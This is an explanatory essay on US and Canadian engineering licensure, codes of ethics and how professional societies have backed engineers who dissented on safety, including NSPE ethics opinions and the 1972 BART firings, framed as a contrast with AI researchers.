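# Engineering societies, ethics codes and dissenting engineers, and what AI researchers lack

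## What makes engineering a profession, and how can a profession back a dissenter?

Engineers who object to an employer's decision on safety grounds can usually cite their profession's written duty to put public safety before the employer's interests. Researchers who object to a decision at an AI company mostly have to appeal to conscience or to norms the company set for itself. Whether that gap matters depends on what an organised profession consists of and what its bodies can do for a member in trouble for speaking up.

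### Who runs what

Engineering in the United States has a course of training, a licence, professional societies, codes of ethics and disciplinary boards. No single organisation runs all of these. This matters for dissenters because the body that might defend a member is separate from the one that can end the member's career.

Universities train engineers, and *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) describes the usual route from there to a licence: a degree from an accredited engineering programme, an exam in the fundamentals around graduation, at least four years of increasingly demanding work, normally under a licensed engineer, and a second exam in a particular discipline. Someone who completes these steps becomes a professional engineer, or PE. The second exam covers only technical knowledge, so many states add a separate test on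 ethics or on their own rules.

State governments issue engineering licences through licensing boards. A licence comes from a government agency and gives legal authority to do a job, while a certification comes from a private body and attests to a skill, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The states and territories have 69 boards for engineers and surveyors, according to *Squared* (2026), the yearbook of the boards' national council, NCEES, and governors appoint most of the members. In 2025, licensed engineers held 277 of the 623 seats and members of the public held 97. Engineers therefore have a large say, as state officials, in judging one another.

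Wyoming passed the first engineering licensing law in 1907. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) traces it to Clarence Johnston, the state engineer, who found that most of the survey maps submitted with irrigation permit applications were inaccurate and of little use. Disasters later played a part, with more states passing laws after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and a gas line exploded in Texas in 1937.

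The licensing boards also handle discipline. Under the Washington Administrative Code (2025), for instance, anyone may file a sworn written complaint against an engineer. Musselman and colleagues describe a typical process in which staff investigate, the board decides whether the complaint has merit, and the engineer has a right to a hearing and an appeal. The board can suspend or revoke a licence. Boards tell one another about their cases, so an engineer can lose the right to practise in one state for misconduct in another. Boards have these powers because their rules of conduct carry the force of law. Each state adapts its rules from the template in NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022).

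A board can do much less *for* a dissenting engineer. Musselman and colleagues list its basic functions as vetting applicants, judging complaints and revising the rules, and they do not include defending a licensee against an employer.

Professional societies write codes of ethics for their own members, but an engineer can practise for a lifetime without joining one. An expelled member loses the membership and perhaps some reputation, but can go on working. A society is also free to support a member in a dispute, and free to stop offering that support. In 1978 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main society for electrical engineers, set up a committee that could discipline members who broke its code, and advise and support members whose jobs were at risk because they had kept to it. Walter Elden, a member who has campaigned for support of this kind, writes in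 IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* that the society stopped supporting members at risk in 1998.

### The seal

A licensed engineer's most tangible power is the authority to seal documents. By signing and putting a personal seal on a drawing or report, the engineer takes responsibility for it, either as its author or as the person in "responsible charge" of those who prepared it. The Wisconsin Administrative Code (2025) requires this seal and signature on building plans filed as public documents. An unlicensed engineer can do the calculations, but a licensed one must take responsibility for them.

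States restrict what an engineer may seal. Louisiana lets engineers seal only documents that are complete, accurate and safe for the public (Louisiana Administrative Code, *Licensees*). North Carolina has barred engineers from sealing work they lack the education or experience to judge, according to *Law* in North Carolina Construction News.

These rules can turn a private objection into a practical obstacle. Suppose a developer wants thinner columns in a car park and the engineer refuses to seal the drawings. The developer cannot file them without a seal, so he has to restore the columns or find another engineer willing to risk a licence by sealing them. The weak point is that a more accommodating engineer may be available. But even then, the refusal has delayed the developer, and the replacement knows that a board may one day ask about those columns.

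None of this helps an engineer whose work needs no seal. In the United States that is most of them.

### The industrial exemption and the licensed share

Employers largely opposed strict licensing when engineering associations began to press for it. According to *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018), they accepted state licensing on the condition that companies could keep using unlicensed engineers for most tasks. Swenty and Swenty write that from 1940 industrial companies stopped fighting the licensing laws and lobbied for exceptions instead. The best known is the industrial exemption, which lets engineers employed by manufacturers and similar firms work without a licence.

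Swenty and Swenty reviewed the licensing laws and rules in force in January 2023 and found exemptions in every state, from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Thirty-eight states exempt engineers at manufacturing companies, 38 exempt people who work in defence, space or aerospace, 32 exempt the staff of private utilities, and 15 exempt research and development. Federal employees need no state licence almost anywhere, because a state generally cannot impose its licensing law on the national government.

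Defenders of the industrial exemption argue that a manufacturer is already liable for its products, so the public has someone to hold to account. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers added in 2014 that many companies operate in several states with different laws. Donald Christiansen wrote in a July 1975 IEEE Spectrum editorial that a large share of engineers, most of them in private industry, regarded state registration as irrelevant and costly.

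In *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes the opposite view and asks the states to abolish the exemptions. Its main argument is that the public is safest when someone in a company's decision-making chain has both the technical expertise and a duty to put safety above everything else, and that a board cannot enforce such a duty on an exempt engineer.

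Swenty and Swenty go further and call the exemption a significant factor in several disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and a gas explosion in Lawrence, Massachusetts, in 2018. They do not show that a licensed engineer would have decided differently in either case. In response to the 2018 explosion, Massachusetts ended its exemption for engineering work done for gas companies, and federal accident investigators urged every state to end the exemption for public utilities.

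The best current estimate is that about one in six American engineers has a licence. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Employed college graduates, by level of highest degree, major occupation*, put the number of working engineers with degrees at 2,263,000 in 2023. Of these, 385,000, or 17%, held a licence or certification whose main field was engineering. Since that figure includes private certificates, the share with a licence may be a little lower.

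Other counts come out higher. NCEES counted 1,021,124 engineering licences across the boards in 2025, but an engineer licensed in four states appears in that total four times. Counting only licences that NCEES lists as held by residents of the licensing state leaves 537,991, which would be about a third of the roughly 1.63 million engineering jobs listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026). But people who have retired or moved into management can keep a licence, and the jobs figure doesn't include them.

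Licensing rates also vary widely between fields. Hur and colleagues found that 31% of civil engineers had a licence in 2012, compared with 9% of electrical engineers and 9% of industrial engineers. Licensing is rarer still in computing. Candidates sat the PE exam nearly 30,000 times in the year to September 2025, and NCEES lists only 26 of those sittings under computer engineering. An engineer who designs bridges very likely has a licence or works beside someone who does, but an engineer who designs car electronics usually has a duty to put the public first only if they have joined a society whose code requires it.

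Licensing reaches further in Canada. Engineers Canada, in *2025 national membership information* (2025), counted 330,639 members of the country's 12 provincial and territorial regulators at the end of 2024. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, so its total per head is roughly five times the number of resident American licences. Part of the difference arises because the Canadian total includes trainees and members who no longer practise. Still, the Canadian system does enrol engineers with the regulator before they qualify. Engineers who arrive from abroad can start work at once in Alberta, according to the provincial regulator, APEGA (2025), but they must work under a licensed professional until they have their own licence. The Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, or OSPE (2026), complains that engineers need a separate licence for every province or territory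 they practise in, with no measurable gain in public safety.

### Five kinds of backing

A profession organised along these lines can back a dissenting engineer in five ways.

- It can supply a written duty. Louisiana's rule tells licensed engineers whose judgement is overruled to spell out the consequences and notify the proper authority of any danger.
- It can give the engineer licensed standing, as when the engineer in the car park example withholds a seal that the developer needs.
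- A society can actively defend a member. In 1975 IEEE's lawyers filed a brief in the lawsuit of three engineers whom the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) had fired after they warned about its train controls.
- It can offer public recognition, such as the Carl Barus Award, which an IEEE society later gave to the same three engineers.
- It can teach the case. Engineering students learn about Roger Boisjoly, who argued against launching Challenger, as an example of an engineer who did the right thing.

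The ways a profession can back a dissenter take effect at different times. The duty and the licence exist before anyone objects, and an engineer can cite them in the meeting where the decision is made. A society can defend a member only once there is a dispute, and only if it chooses to. Awards and lessons generally come after the dispute is over, too late to affect the decision or the dissenter's job.

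### Legitimacy, credibility and protection

A dissenter needs at least three things from other people. Legitimacy means that others see the dissenter as entitled, or even obliged, to speak. Credibility means that they believe what the dissenter says about the danger. Protection means safeguards against dismissal and other reprisals, or a remedy afterwards. Having one does not guarantee the others, as an invented case shows.

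An engineer at a company that makes passenger lifts concludes that a new brake will fail when it overheats. Her managers decide to sell it anyway, and she objects.

In one version of the story, she has only legitimacy. Everybody agrees that she was right to speak. Her society's code required her to, and her colleagues say they would have done the same. But she has tested only two brakes, other engineers blame the failures on a faulty test rig, and the company fires her without having to pay her anything.

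Now suppose she has tested two hundred brakes and sends the confidential results to a newspaper. Everyone accepts the results, including her managers, who recall the lifts. But her colleagues think she betrayed the firm by going outside it before raising the problem with the chief engineer, and the company lawfully dismisses her for breach of confidence.

Or suppose a union contract makes her almost impossible to fire. She works on door mechanisms, her colleagues think the brake is none of her concern, and no one finds her calculations persuasive. She keeps her job, but the company still sells the brake.

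A written duty would fairly clearly help her legitimacy, because she can use it to show that she is not merely being difficult. How it would affect her credibility is less clear, because a rule that obliges her to report a danger is no evidence that the danger exists. A licence might do more, since it shows that a state board has checked her competence. But the board checked whether she met a minimum standard across a whole discipline, and a manager could accept that she did and still doubt her figures for this particular brake.

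## What does a code of ethics ask of an engineer who is overruled on safety?

America's earliest engineering codes put the employer's interests first. Engineers took more than sixty years to put public safety ahead of those interests, and a dissenter still has to work out much of what to do under the current codes.

### From the employer to the public

After Schuyler Wheeler, president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), a forerunner of IEEE, gave an address on engineering honour in 1906, the institute had him and two colleagues draft a code of ethics. Members debated it at Niagara Falls in June 1907. Under one rule in the draft, engineers who operated machinery and found a dangerous defect had to tell their employer and urge a repair, and should withdraw if the danger remained. According to the transcript, *Discussion on "Proposed Code of Ethics"* (Wheeler, McClellan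 and Stott, 1907), Henry Stott called this "purely academic" and asked whether any operating engineer in the room would do it.

Stott thought that if an employer couldn't fix a fault straight away, the engineer should stand by the machine until someone could. He had a serious point, because a power station with a cracked boiler is hardly safer once the engineer who knows about the crack has left.

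The code that AIEE adopted in March 1912 had no rule about withdrawing over a danger. According to *Electrical Engineers' Code of Principles*, a newspaper report of the time, the committee that compiled the code had by then been joined by Stott, who was in charge of motive power at New York's Interborough Rapid Transit company. It is unclear whether he had the rule removed. Wheeler, another member, was president of an electrical company and so was also likely to see things from an employer's side.

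*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reprints the 1912 text, which made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". Engineers had to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects, but they had to tell only the client or employer about them. They were also supposed to take technical criticism to engineering societies or the technical press and keep it out of the newspapers. An engineer whose employer ignored a warning could raise the matter among other engineers, or perhaps resign under a separate clause about enterprises of "questionable character", but the public would probably never hear of it.

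Other early codes had even less on safety. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted six prohibitions in 1914, against practices such as undercutting another engineer's fees and boastful advertising, and none mentions danger. The American Association of Engineers did declare in 1924 that the duty to the public welfare was "paramount to all other obligations", but Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that none of the early attempts at reform achieved much.

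The lasting change came through the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of the engineering societies. All eight major societies adopted, or at least assented to, its canons in 1947, and AIEE incorporated them into its own code in 1950. According to Herkert's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, engineers now had to have "due regard" for the life and health of the public, and of employees whom their work might affect. This was still a weak demand, because someone can give safety due regard and then decide that the delivery date matters more.

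By 1977 the council's canons required engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. Under the accompanying guidelines, engineers whose judgement was overruled had to inform the client or employer of the possible consequences and notify "other proper authority" as appropriate. The newer wording spread widely, but the Institute of Transportation Engineers still asks its members only for "due regard", according to NCEES's side-by-side comparison, *U.S. Codes of Ethics* (2019).

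The newer clause does not define "the public", and it no longer mentions employees. Luegenbiehl and Davis take the public to be people who are vulnerable to an engineer's work because they lack the information, technical knowledge or time to judge it for themselves. On that reading, an employee can belong to the public too, if nobody has told her about the risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis reject defining the public as everyone more or less equally, because then a fume that harms only people with bad lungs would not endanger it. They also reject defining it as anyone at all, because some risk to somebody always remains, so engineers could never build a mountain tunnel.

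### What the IEEE code adds

IEEE's current code (2020) commits members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The 1990 *Code of Ethics* was milder and had members accept responsibility for making decisions "consistent with" public safety. Both versions require members to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public or the environment. Neither specifies whom members should tell, or what to do if a manager has already rejected the warning.

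The 2020 revision added a rule against retaliation. Members promise to support colleagues in following the code and "to not retaliate against individuals reporting a violation". IEEE's separate code of conduct (2014) already contained a similar promise.

This rule is of limited use to a dissenting engineer. It binds only members, so a manager who never joined IEEE doesn't break the code by firing an engineer who reported a violation. It also covers only reports of violations, and a danger isn't always a violation. An engineer who reports that a colleague hid a failed test is clearly covered, but one who thinks her honest colleagues have underestimated a risk may not be.

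### The NSPE procedure

NSPE's code, last revised in 2019, comes closer to a set of instructions. If an engineer judged a design unsafe and her manager overruled her, then under the code, she would proceed roughly as follows.

1. She decides whether the circumstances endanger life or property. If they do not, the rule on overruled judgement does not apply.
2. She notifies her employer or client. They already know that she disagrees, so presumably she has to tell them plainly that someone may get hurt.
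3. She notifies "such other authority as may be appropriate".
4. She refuses to complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the employer insists, she notifies the proper authorities and withdraws from the project.
5. If she knows of an alleged violation of the code, she reports it to professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities, and cooperates with them.

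The code does not require an engineer to notify her employer before she notifies another authority. The rule on overruled judgement joins the two with "and". It sets no waiting period and doesn't require her to appeal to every level of management before she goes outside. Most engineers would tell the employer first, and NSPE assumes in its rulings that they will.

The phrase "appropriate authority" could mean a building inspector, a federal regulator or a licensing board. There may be no agency with power over a new kind of product. A newspaper is not an authority in any ordinary sense, but a separate rule allows engineers to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and the subject.

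The code's rules on confidentiality conflict. One rule forbids engineers to reveal information without the employer's consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. That exception would cover a report to an appropriate authority. But a later rule forbids disclosing confidential business or technical information without consent and has no exception, so an employer could cite it against an engineer who made such a report.

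NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which answers questions about the code and publishes its opinions, decided in *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976) that an engineer had to give his findings to the pollution authority. A corporation had hired him to help show that its waste would leave a body of water within environmental standards. He concluded that it wouldn't, and the corporation ended his contract, paid him and told him not to write a report. He later learned that the corporation had presented data that contradicted his findings at a public hearing.

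### A right to speak and a duty to speak

The Board's opinions are advisory, and it has no power over anyone's job or licence. But they are the fullest account of how the rule for engineers whose judgement is overruled works in practice, and two of them show when a right to speak up becomes a duty.

In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defence contractor reviewed subcontractors' plans. He told his superiors that one subcontractor's work was inadequate and would cause excessive cost and delay. They rejected his advice. After a further exchange of memos, they put a critical note in his file, placed him on three months' probation and warned him that he might be dismissed. He asked the Board whether he had an obligation, or a right, to keep pressing the matter or to report it.

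NSPE's Board answered that he had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience", but no duty. Nobody's safety was at stake, but the Board thought it too narrow to dismiss the question on that ground, because wasting large amounts of public money affects the public's *welfare*, which the code also protects. Yet it held that the code requires engineers to report and withdraw only when the circumstances endanger public health, safety and welfare.

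This reasoning isn't quite consistent. If waste on that scale harms public welfare, and engineers must report threats to public welfare, then he had a duty to report it. In practice, the Board seems to have limited the duty to physical dangers. That limit is sensible, since otherwise engineers would have to report every bloated contract, but the Board did not derive it from the code's wording.

In Case 88-6, a city engineer was the only licensed engineer in a responsible post in her city's government. Food-processing plants sent large amounts of vegetable waste into the sewage system, partly during the rainy season, and she warned the city administrator that the disposal plant could not handle it. He replied that they would face the problem when it came. After she spoke privately to city council members, he ordered her to discuss the matter only with him or risk her job. When she raised it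 with other officials again, he put a technician in charge of the sewage system and placed her on probation. She kept advising the technician in secret. That winter, heavy storms filled the waste ponds until they were about to overflow into the river, and state law required someone to report this to the state water pollution authority.

The engineer had warned her boss, gone over his head and put her job at risk, but the Board in NSPE's *Whistleblowing* concluded that she had failed in her duty. It reasoned that city officials were not the "proper authorities", because they were the people ignoring the problem, and that she should have known to go to the state. It also found that giving up responsibility for the plant did not amount to withdrawing from the project. The Board wrote that her inaction appeared to make her an "accessory" to what the officials had done.

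The Board admitted that it could not say exactly when she should have gone to the state. It suggested the point at which she was reasonably certain that neither the administrator nor the council would act and, in her professional judgement, the public was probably in danger. So an engineer need not wait for proof of danger or for the first spill. A later NSPE opinion, *Duty of Government Engineer*, reviews both cases as precedents.

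In both opinions the Board warned that whistleblowers, people who expose a wrong or a danger in their own organisation, may well lose their jobs. It did not accept that risk as an excuse where public safety was at stake. The city engineer had a demanding duty, and the opinion offered her no financial help if she lost her job for carrying it out.

### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George drew the line between permission and duty differently in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. On his account, an engineer may go public when three conditions hold:

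- The product will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The engineer has reported the danger to her superiors and made her moral concern clear.
- Her superiors have done nothing effective, and she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

She is *obliged* to go public only if two further conditions hold:

- She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
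- She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The extra conditions reflect how much whistleblowers can lose. De George did not think morality requires engineers to be heroes, and it would be harsh to demand that someone give up a career for a warning that nobody will believe or act on.

These conditions work well when the danger is clear, but less well when it is serious and uncertain. The lift engineer discussed earlier had tested only two brakes, on a suspect rig. Suppose both failed and her managers refuse to pay for more tests. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the design is at fault. If it is, a lift will probably fall with people inside.

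She has argued her case all the way up to the board, so she has met the conditions about internal channels. Whether she may go public then depends on how strictly one reads "will" in De George's condition about harm. A literal reading would forbid her to speak, because the brake will probably turn out to be fine, but it can't be the intended one, since it would also rule out warnings about most accidents before they happen. If a substantial risk of death counts as serious harm, she may speak.

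But she has no duty to, because two failures on a suspect rig would not convince an impartial observer that the brake is dangerous. This is awkward, since her evidence is thin only because the company refused to pay for more testing. That refusal left the public at risk and also released her from any duty to disclose it.

She can avoid much of this by making a more modest claim. An impartial observer may well doubt that the brake is dangerous, but would surely agree that nobody should sell a lift brake after it has failed both of its tests. She has excellent evidence for this claim. She would still need reason to think that going public would get the brake tested, which may depend on whether an inspector or a customer can insist on a test.

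The NSPE Board's approach is in some ways more demanding than De George's. It relies on the engineer's own professional judgement, while De George requires evidence that would persuade an outsider, and it doesn't require her to expect success. This is probably because the city engineer had to inform a state agency, which could investigate without alarming anyone, while De George was writing about telling the public. It makes sense to require less evidence for calling an inspector than for calling a newspaper. The Board's phrase "probable danger" still doesn't settle the lift case, because a one-in-four chance of a falling lift is certainly a danger, but a fault in the brake is not probable.

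### Can a code create a duty?

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher John Ladd argued that the whole search for a code of professional ethics was confused. He held that people settle ethical questions by argument, so a professional society can't settle them by a vote of its members. If the society attaches penalties to its rules, he thought, they become more like laws than ethics. He also denied that professionals have a special morality, and held that they have the same duties as everyone else, applied to unusual work.

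If a rule in a code requires something engineers ought to do anyway, the code adds nothing. If they have no other reason to do it, writing it down doesn't give them one.

Ladd is largely right about the public-safety clause. An electrical engineer in 1911 who knew that a generator might kill someone already had a duty to do something about it, whatever AIEE thought, and that duty didn't grow stronger in 1947 or 1977. But a general duty to prevent harm leaves open who should act, whom they should tell and when, and a group can usefully decide these things. For example, no one can deduce from the wrongness of killing that a city engineer should call the state water authority rather than keep lobbying the council.

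Michael Davis, co-author of the 1992 guide to the codes, argues in *Ethics and engineering* that claiming to be an engineer commits a person to the code, even if they never promised to follow it. IEEE members have promised, since they agree to the code when they join, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*. Davis's argument is meant to cover engineers who made no such promise, and it rests on fairness. Engineers who can refuse dangerous work benefit from other engineers' willingness to refuse it too, so they owe the same restraint in return.

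A code can make an act wrong even if no law forbids it. Suppose the lift engineer refuses to approve the brake. Her firm is exempt from licensing law, so her manager gives the form to a colleague, who signs it without reading the test results because he wants to get home. Suppose also that no statute covers what he did. He was careless with or without a code, but if engineers generally follow a code that puts safety first, he also wronged her. She took a risk by refusing, and it was worth taking only because she could expect other engineers not to sign in her place without checking. He made her refusal useless while benefiting from the trust that engineers like her have earned for the profession.

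The argument depends on engineers following the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept this, and say a code nobody followed would be a "dead letter". If most engineers would have signed the form, she had no good reason to expect anything else, and his only fault is the carelessness.

A code's content also matters, because societies have sometimes used codes to protect their members' incomes or to spare employers worry. NSPE's code forbade engineers to compete for work on price until the society lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1978. Members who offered a town a cheaper bridge before then broke the code, but did hardly anything immoral.

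In 1965 the Board of Ethical Review held that a group of engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it. That same year, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the society added a rule on strikes to its code, and the code banned engineers from joining strikes and picket lines until 2001. Those engineers would have breached the code if they had also picketed the factory, though it is hard to see why picketing would have been wrong.

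## Have engineering societies defended members who were fired for raising safety concerns?

Engineering societies have defended fired members a few times, usually after the dismissal and without getting anyone's job back. In the best-documented attempt, two societies took up the case of three engineers whom BART fired in March 1972. One of the societies nearly disciplined its own members for helping them.

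### What the three engineers found

BART, a public body governed by a board of 12 directors, was building a railway through three counties around San Francisco Bay, with trains that would run at up to 80 miles an hour. PBTB, a consortium of three engineering firms, oversaw the construction. In 1967 Westinghouse won a $26 million contract for the automatic train control, which sets each train's speed and stops it at stations.

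The main account of the dispute is Stephen Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, first published in 1973. Unger, who taught at Columbia University, worked from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles but did not interview the participants. He was also not a neutral historian, since he went on to lead the campaign for IEEE to support the three engineers.

Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART since 1966, thought that nobody was properly supervising Westinghouse. BART left the job to PBTB, which he believed was not set up to do it. After ten months working with Westinghouse's computer group, he had grave doubts. Starting in April 1969, he wrote five memos to his superiors. In one report he predicted that the full system would fail every three and a half hours on average, which would stop a train nearly six times in each 20-hour operating day.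 His managers made no significant response.

Max Blankenzee, a programmer who joined Hjortsvang in 1971, sent memos of his own and got vague replies and warnings not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, monitored the contractors installing and testing the control equipment. He thought BART and PBTB were supervising this work unprofessionally and that the opening dates BART gave the public were obviously unrealistic. His managers ignored him too.

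### The approach to Daniel Helix

In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART director, and gave him written material. Helix consulted two other directors, sent a report to the whole board and top management, and then told the press. Hjortsvang said afterwards that publicity was the worst thing he could imagine happening to their proposals.

At a public board meeting in late February 1972, a consulting engineer, Edward Burfine, presented the criticisms, and PBTB and Westinghouse defended their work. The directors backed management by ten votes to two, or eight to two according to one of Unger's sources.

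BART's managers then began trying to find out who had talked to Helix. About a week after the meeting, they told the three engineers to resign or be fired. The engineers refused to resign, and BART fired them without written reasons or an appeal. Hjortsvang said that the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused them of disloyalty.

The three engineers do not seem to have done anything wrong by going to Helix. The directors headed the engineers' own organisation, so this was still an internal channel, even by De George's conditions. Some months before the firings, Bruder had refused to talk to a local reporter. If anything, the reasoning that NSPE's Board of Ethical Review later applied to the city engineer would have required the three to do more. Perhaps they should have gone to a state regulator once the directors had voted their criticisms down, though they had about a week to do so before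 they were fired.

When managers asked, the engineers falsely denied having prompted Helix to act. Frightened people often do this, but it was a serious mistake that hurt them later.

### The Fremont accident and the reviews

BART began carrying passengers on 11 September 1972. On 2 October, a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont and injured several people. Unger explains in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, a later encyclopaedia entry, that a short circuit in a transistor had corrupted a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed down.

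The Fremont accident supported the three engineers' broader complaint that the train control was badly engineered and badly supervised, but Unger goes a little too far in calling it a decisive confirmation of their concerns. Hjortsvang's best-known prediction was about failures that would stop trains, which is a nuisance but fairly safe. At Fremont the failure made a train speed up, and nothing in Unger's account suggests that any of the three had predicted that fault.

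The official reviews support it better. In November 1972 the state legislature's analyst, A. A. Post, reported several instances of mismanagement. In January 1973 a panel of three eminent engineers, working for the state senate, found the engineering of the train control substandard. One of them, Bernard Oliver, a former president of IEEE, wrote to a Westinghouse vice-president that the design "did not enjoy the attention of your top people".

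The repairs took years. In 1975 BART was installing a $1.3 million backup system, which Westinghouse still thought unnecessary. In July 1976, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Seventh Interim Opinion* (1977), the commission's staff submitted a list of 67 safety-related items that needed correcting. That September the commission ordered BART to deal with four urgent ones. Unger later wrote that BART had come to provide very good service after spending millions more on the controls.

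Within a year of the dismissals, the legislature and a panel of experts had largely accepted what the three engineers had been saying, but this did not help the engineers. Post's report acknowledged a professional society's work as its starting point but did not mention the three men who had alerted the society.

### How the California society divided

That society was the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE), the state branch of NSPE. Bruder, a licensed engineer and CSPE member, phoned its president, William Jones, on 23 February 1972, just before the board meeting, and asked for support.

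CSPE responded quickly at first. Jones contacted the society's local Diablo Chapter, where Roy Anderson and Gilbert Verdugo looked into the engineers' claims and corroborated the main points. After the firings, Jones tried to reach Stokes but never got through. He spoke to BART's chief engineer, who was surprised by CSPE's interest, but BART's top managers refused to meet the society.

CSPE then investigated both the dismissals and the railway. Jones declared that the three had acted in the best interest of public welfare. In June 1972 CSPE sent the state senate a report by Anderson, and the Diablo Chapter circulated a petition for a legislative inquiry. The petition made several specific charges against BART but did not mention the firings. The society also took tentative steps towards a court action for the three engineers but never followed through.

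In November 1972 some of CSPE's officers, including Jones, who had asked the Diablo Chapter to investigate, charged the chapter with unethical behaviour over its investigation. They relied on a rule in the code of ethics against criticising other engineers. The crash at Fremont a month earlier had given clear grounds for criticism.

CSPE's board rejected the charges and commended the chapter for its efforts to protect the public. But by the end of the year the society had ended its involvement, "apparently", Unger writes, because of pressure from members who worked for the firms in the PBTB consortium.

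Anderson (1974) concluded from his chapter's experience that engineering societies, as they were then constituted, could "probably" not protect engineers who acted on their ethics to keep the public safe. *Ethical professionals without support* appeared in an IEEE committee's newsletter.

He was generalising from one case, and he was one of the people his own society had charged. Still, the case was a favourable one for a society to take on. Bruder was a licensed member who asked for help before BART fired him, the president was sympathetic, two members checked the facts, and an accident bore out the safety concerns within months. CSPE got the warning to legislators who could act on it, but was much less effective at defending the people who gave it.

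### IEEE's brief

IEEE took up the case later, when its Committee on Social Implications of Technology published Unger's article in September 1973. In March 1974 the committee passed a resolution, by 16 votes to none, asking IEEE's board to set up a permanent mechanism for supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them in jeopardy, and to intervene immediately for the BART engineers. *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, a 2017 IEEE Spectrum article by Unger, Walter Elden and four other members, quotes the resolution. The support the committee had in mind included mediation, formal investigations with published findings, lawsuits and public condemnation of unfair employers.

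The three engineers were by then suing BART for $885,000. They alleged breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights, and Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. IEEE's leaders agreed to file an amicus brief, a written argument to the court from someone outside the lawsuit. Frank Cummings, a lawyer who advised IEEE's US activities committee, drafted it with Jill Cummings, and IEEE filed it in January 1975.

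Their argument ran roughly as follows.

1. Engineers have an obligation to protect public safety. Professional ethics are evidence of this, so the court should admit that evidence.
2. Because engineers have this obligation, the law should read an unwritten term into every engineer's employment contract: the engineer will protect the public.
3. An employer who fires an engineer wholly or largely for acting to protect the public breaches that term.
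4. So if this was why BART fired the three engineers, BART broke its contracts with them.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, although the drafters missed some of the evidence for it. According to IEEE, they did not know that its predecessor, AIEE, had adopted the engineering council's canons in 1950.

The second premise is a much stronger claim, because an employer like BART never signs a society's code. The lawyers were in effect asking the court to bind employers to a promise that engineers had made to each other. The natural defence is that an employer who hires an engineer knows what engineers are supposed to do and so can't reasonably object when they do it, just as a hospital couldn't reasonably object to a surgeon insisting on sterile instruments.

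There is also a gap between the second premise and the third. The unwritten term is a promise by the engineer, and it isn't obvious how an employer can break it. The argument also needs the principle that one party to a contract may not punish the other for performing it. That principle is reasonable, and most people would probably accept it, but much of the argument depends on it.

As Unger summarises the brief, an engineer needed to have made a bona fide effort to meet the obligation to be protected. The lawyers did not ask that the engineer also turn out to be right, so the lift engineer with two failed brakes could have relied on such a rule even if the brakes later proved sound.

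IEEE took no position on the facts. It worded the fourth step of its argument as a conditional and did not say that BART had fired these engineers for protecting the public. Unger reports that IEEE meant the brief to set out general principles rather than to side directly with the three men. IEEE Spectrum has described the argument as resting on the public-policy exception, which bars an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy. Lawyers used the ideas in later cases, but the BART case never reached a judgment, so it gave them no precedent to cite.

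### The settlement

Shortly after IEEE filed its brief, BART offered to settle, and the three engineers accepted a reported total of $75,000, about 8% of what they had sued for.

According to Unger, the engineers settled because they were short of money, they could not be sure of winning, and their false denial to management had weakened their case. Even under the argument in IEEE's brief, BART could have told a jury that it fired them for lying, and the engineers would then have had to show that their safety warnings were still a large part of the reason they were fired.

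The timing of the offer suggests that the brief may have helped. But defendants settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and BART had refused to explain even the dismissals. The engineers took one to two years to re-establish their careers. In 1978 they became the first winners of the Barus Award, and each received $750.

### Virginia Edgerton and Salvador Castro

IEEE took longer to act on the request for permanent procedures. In 1977, members of its board wanted procedures only to discipline members, while its board for US activities also wanted procedures to support members. IEEE set up the Member Conduct Committee in 1978 as a compromise.

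Its first support case was Virginia Edgerton's. She had worked on a computer system in New York City, and lost her job after warning in a memo that a program she was responsible for might slow the police's response to emergency calls. According to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, she telephoned Elden in 1977, and he referred her to Unger because of his experience with BART.

IEEE's board approved support for her in 1979. The Member Conduct Committee did not publicise this, so the Committee on Social Implications of Technology did. According to IEEE Spectrum's 2021 profile of Elden, *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, the city neither rehired her nor acknowledged any problem with its emergency system. The support may have helped her reputation, but it evidently did not change the city's position.

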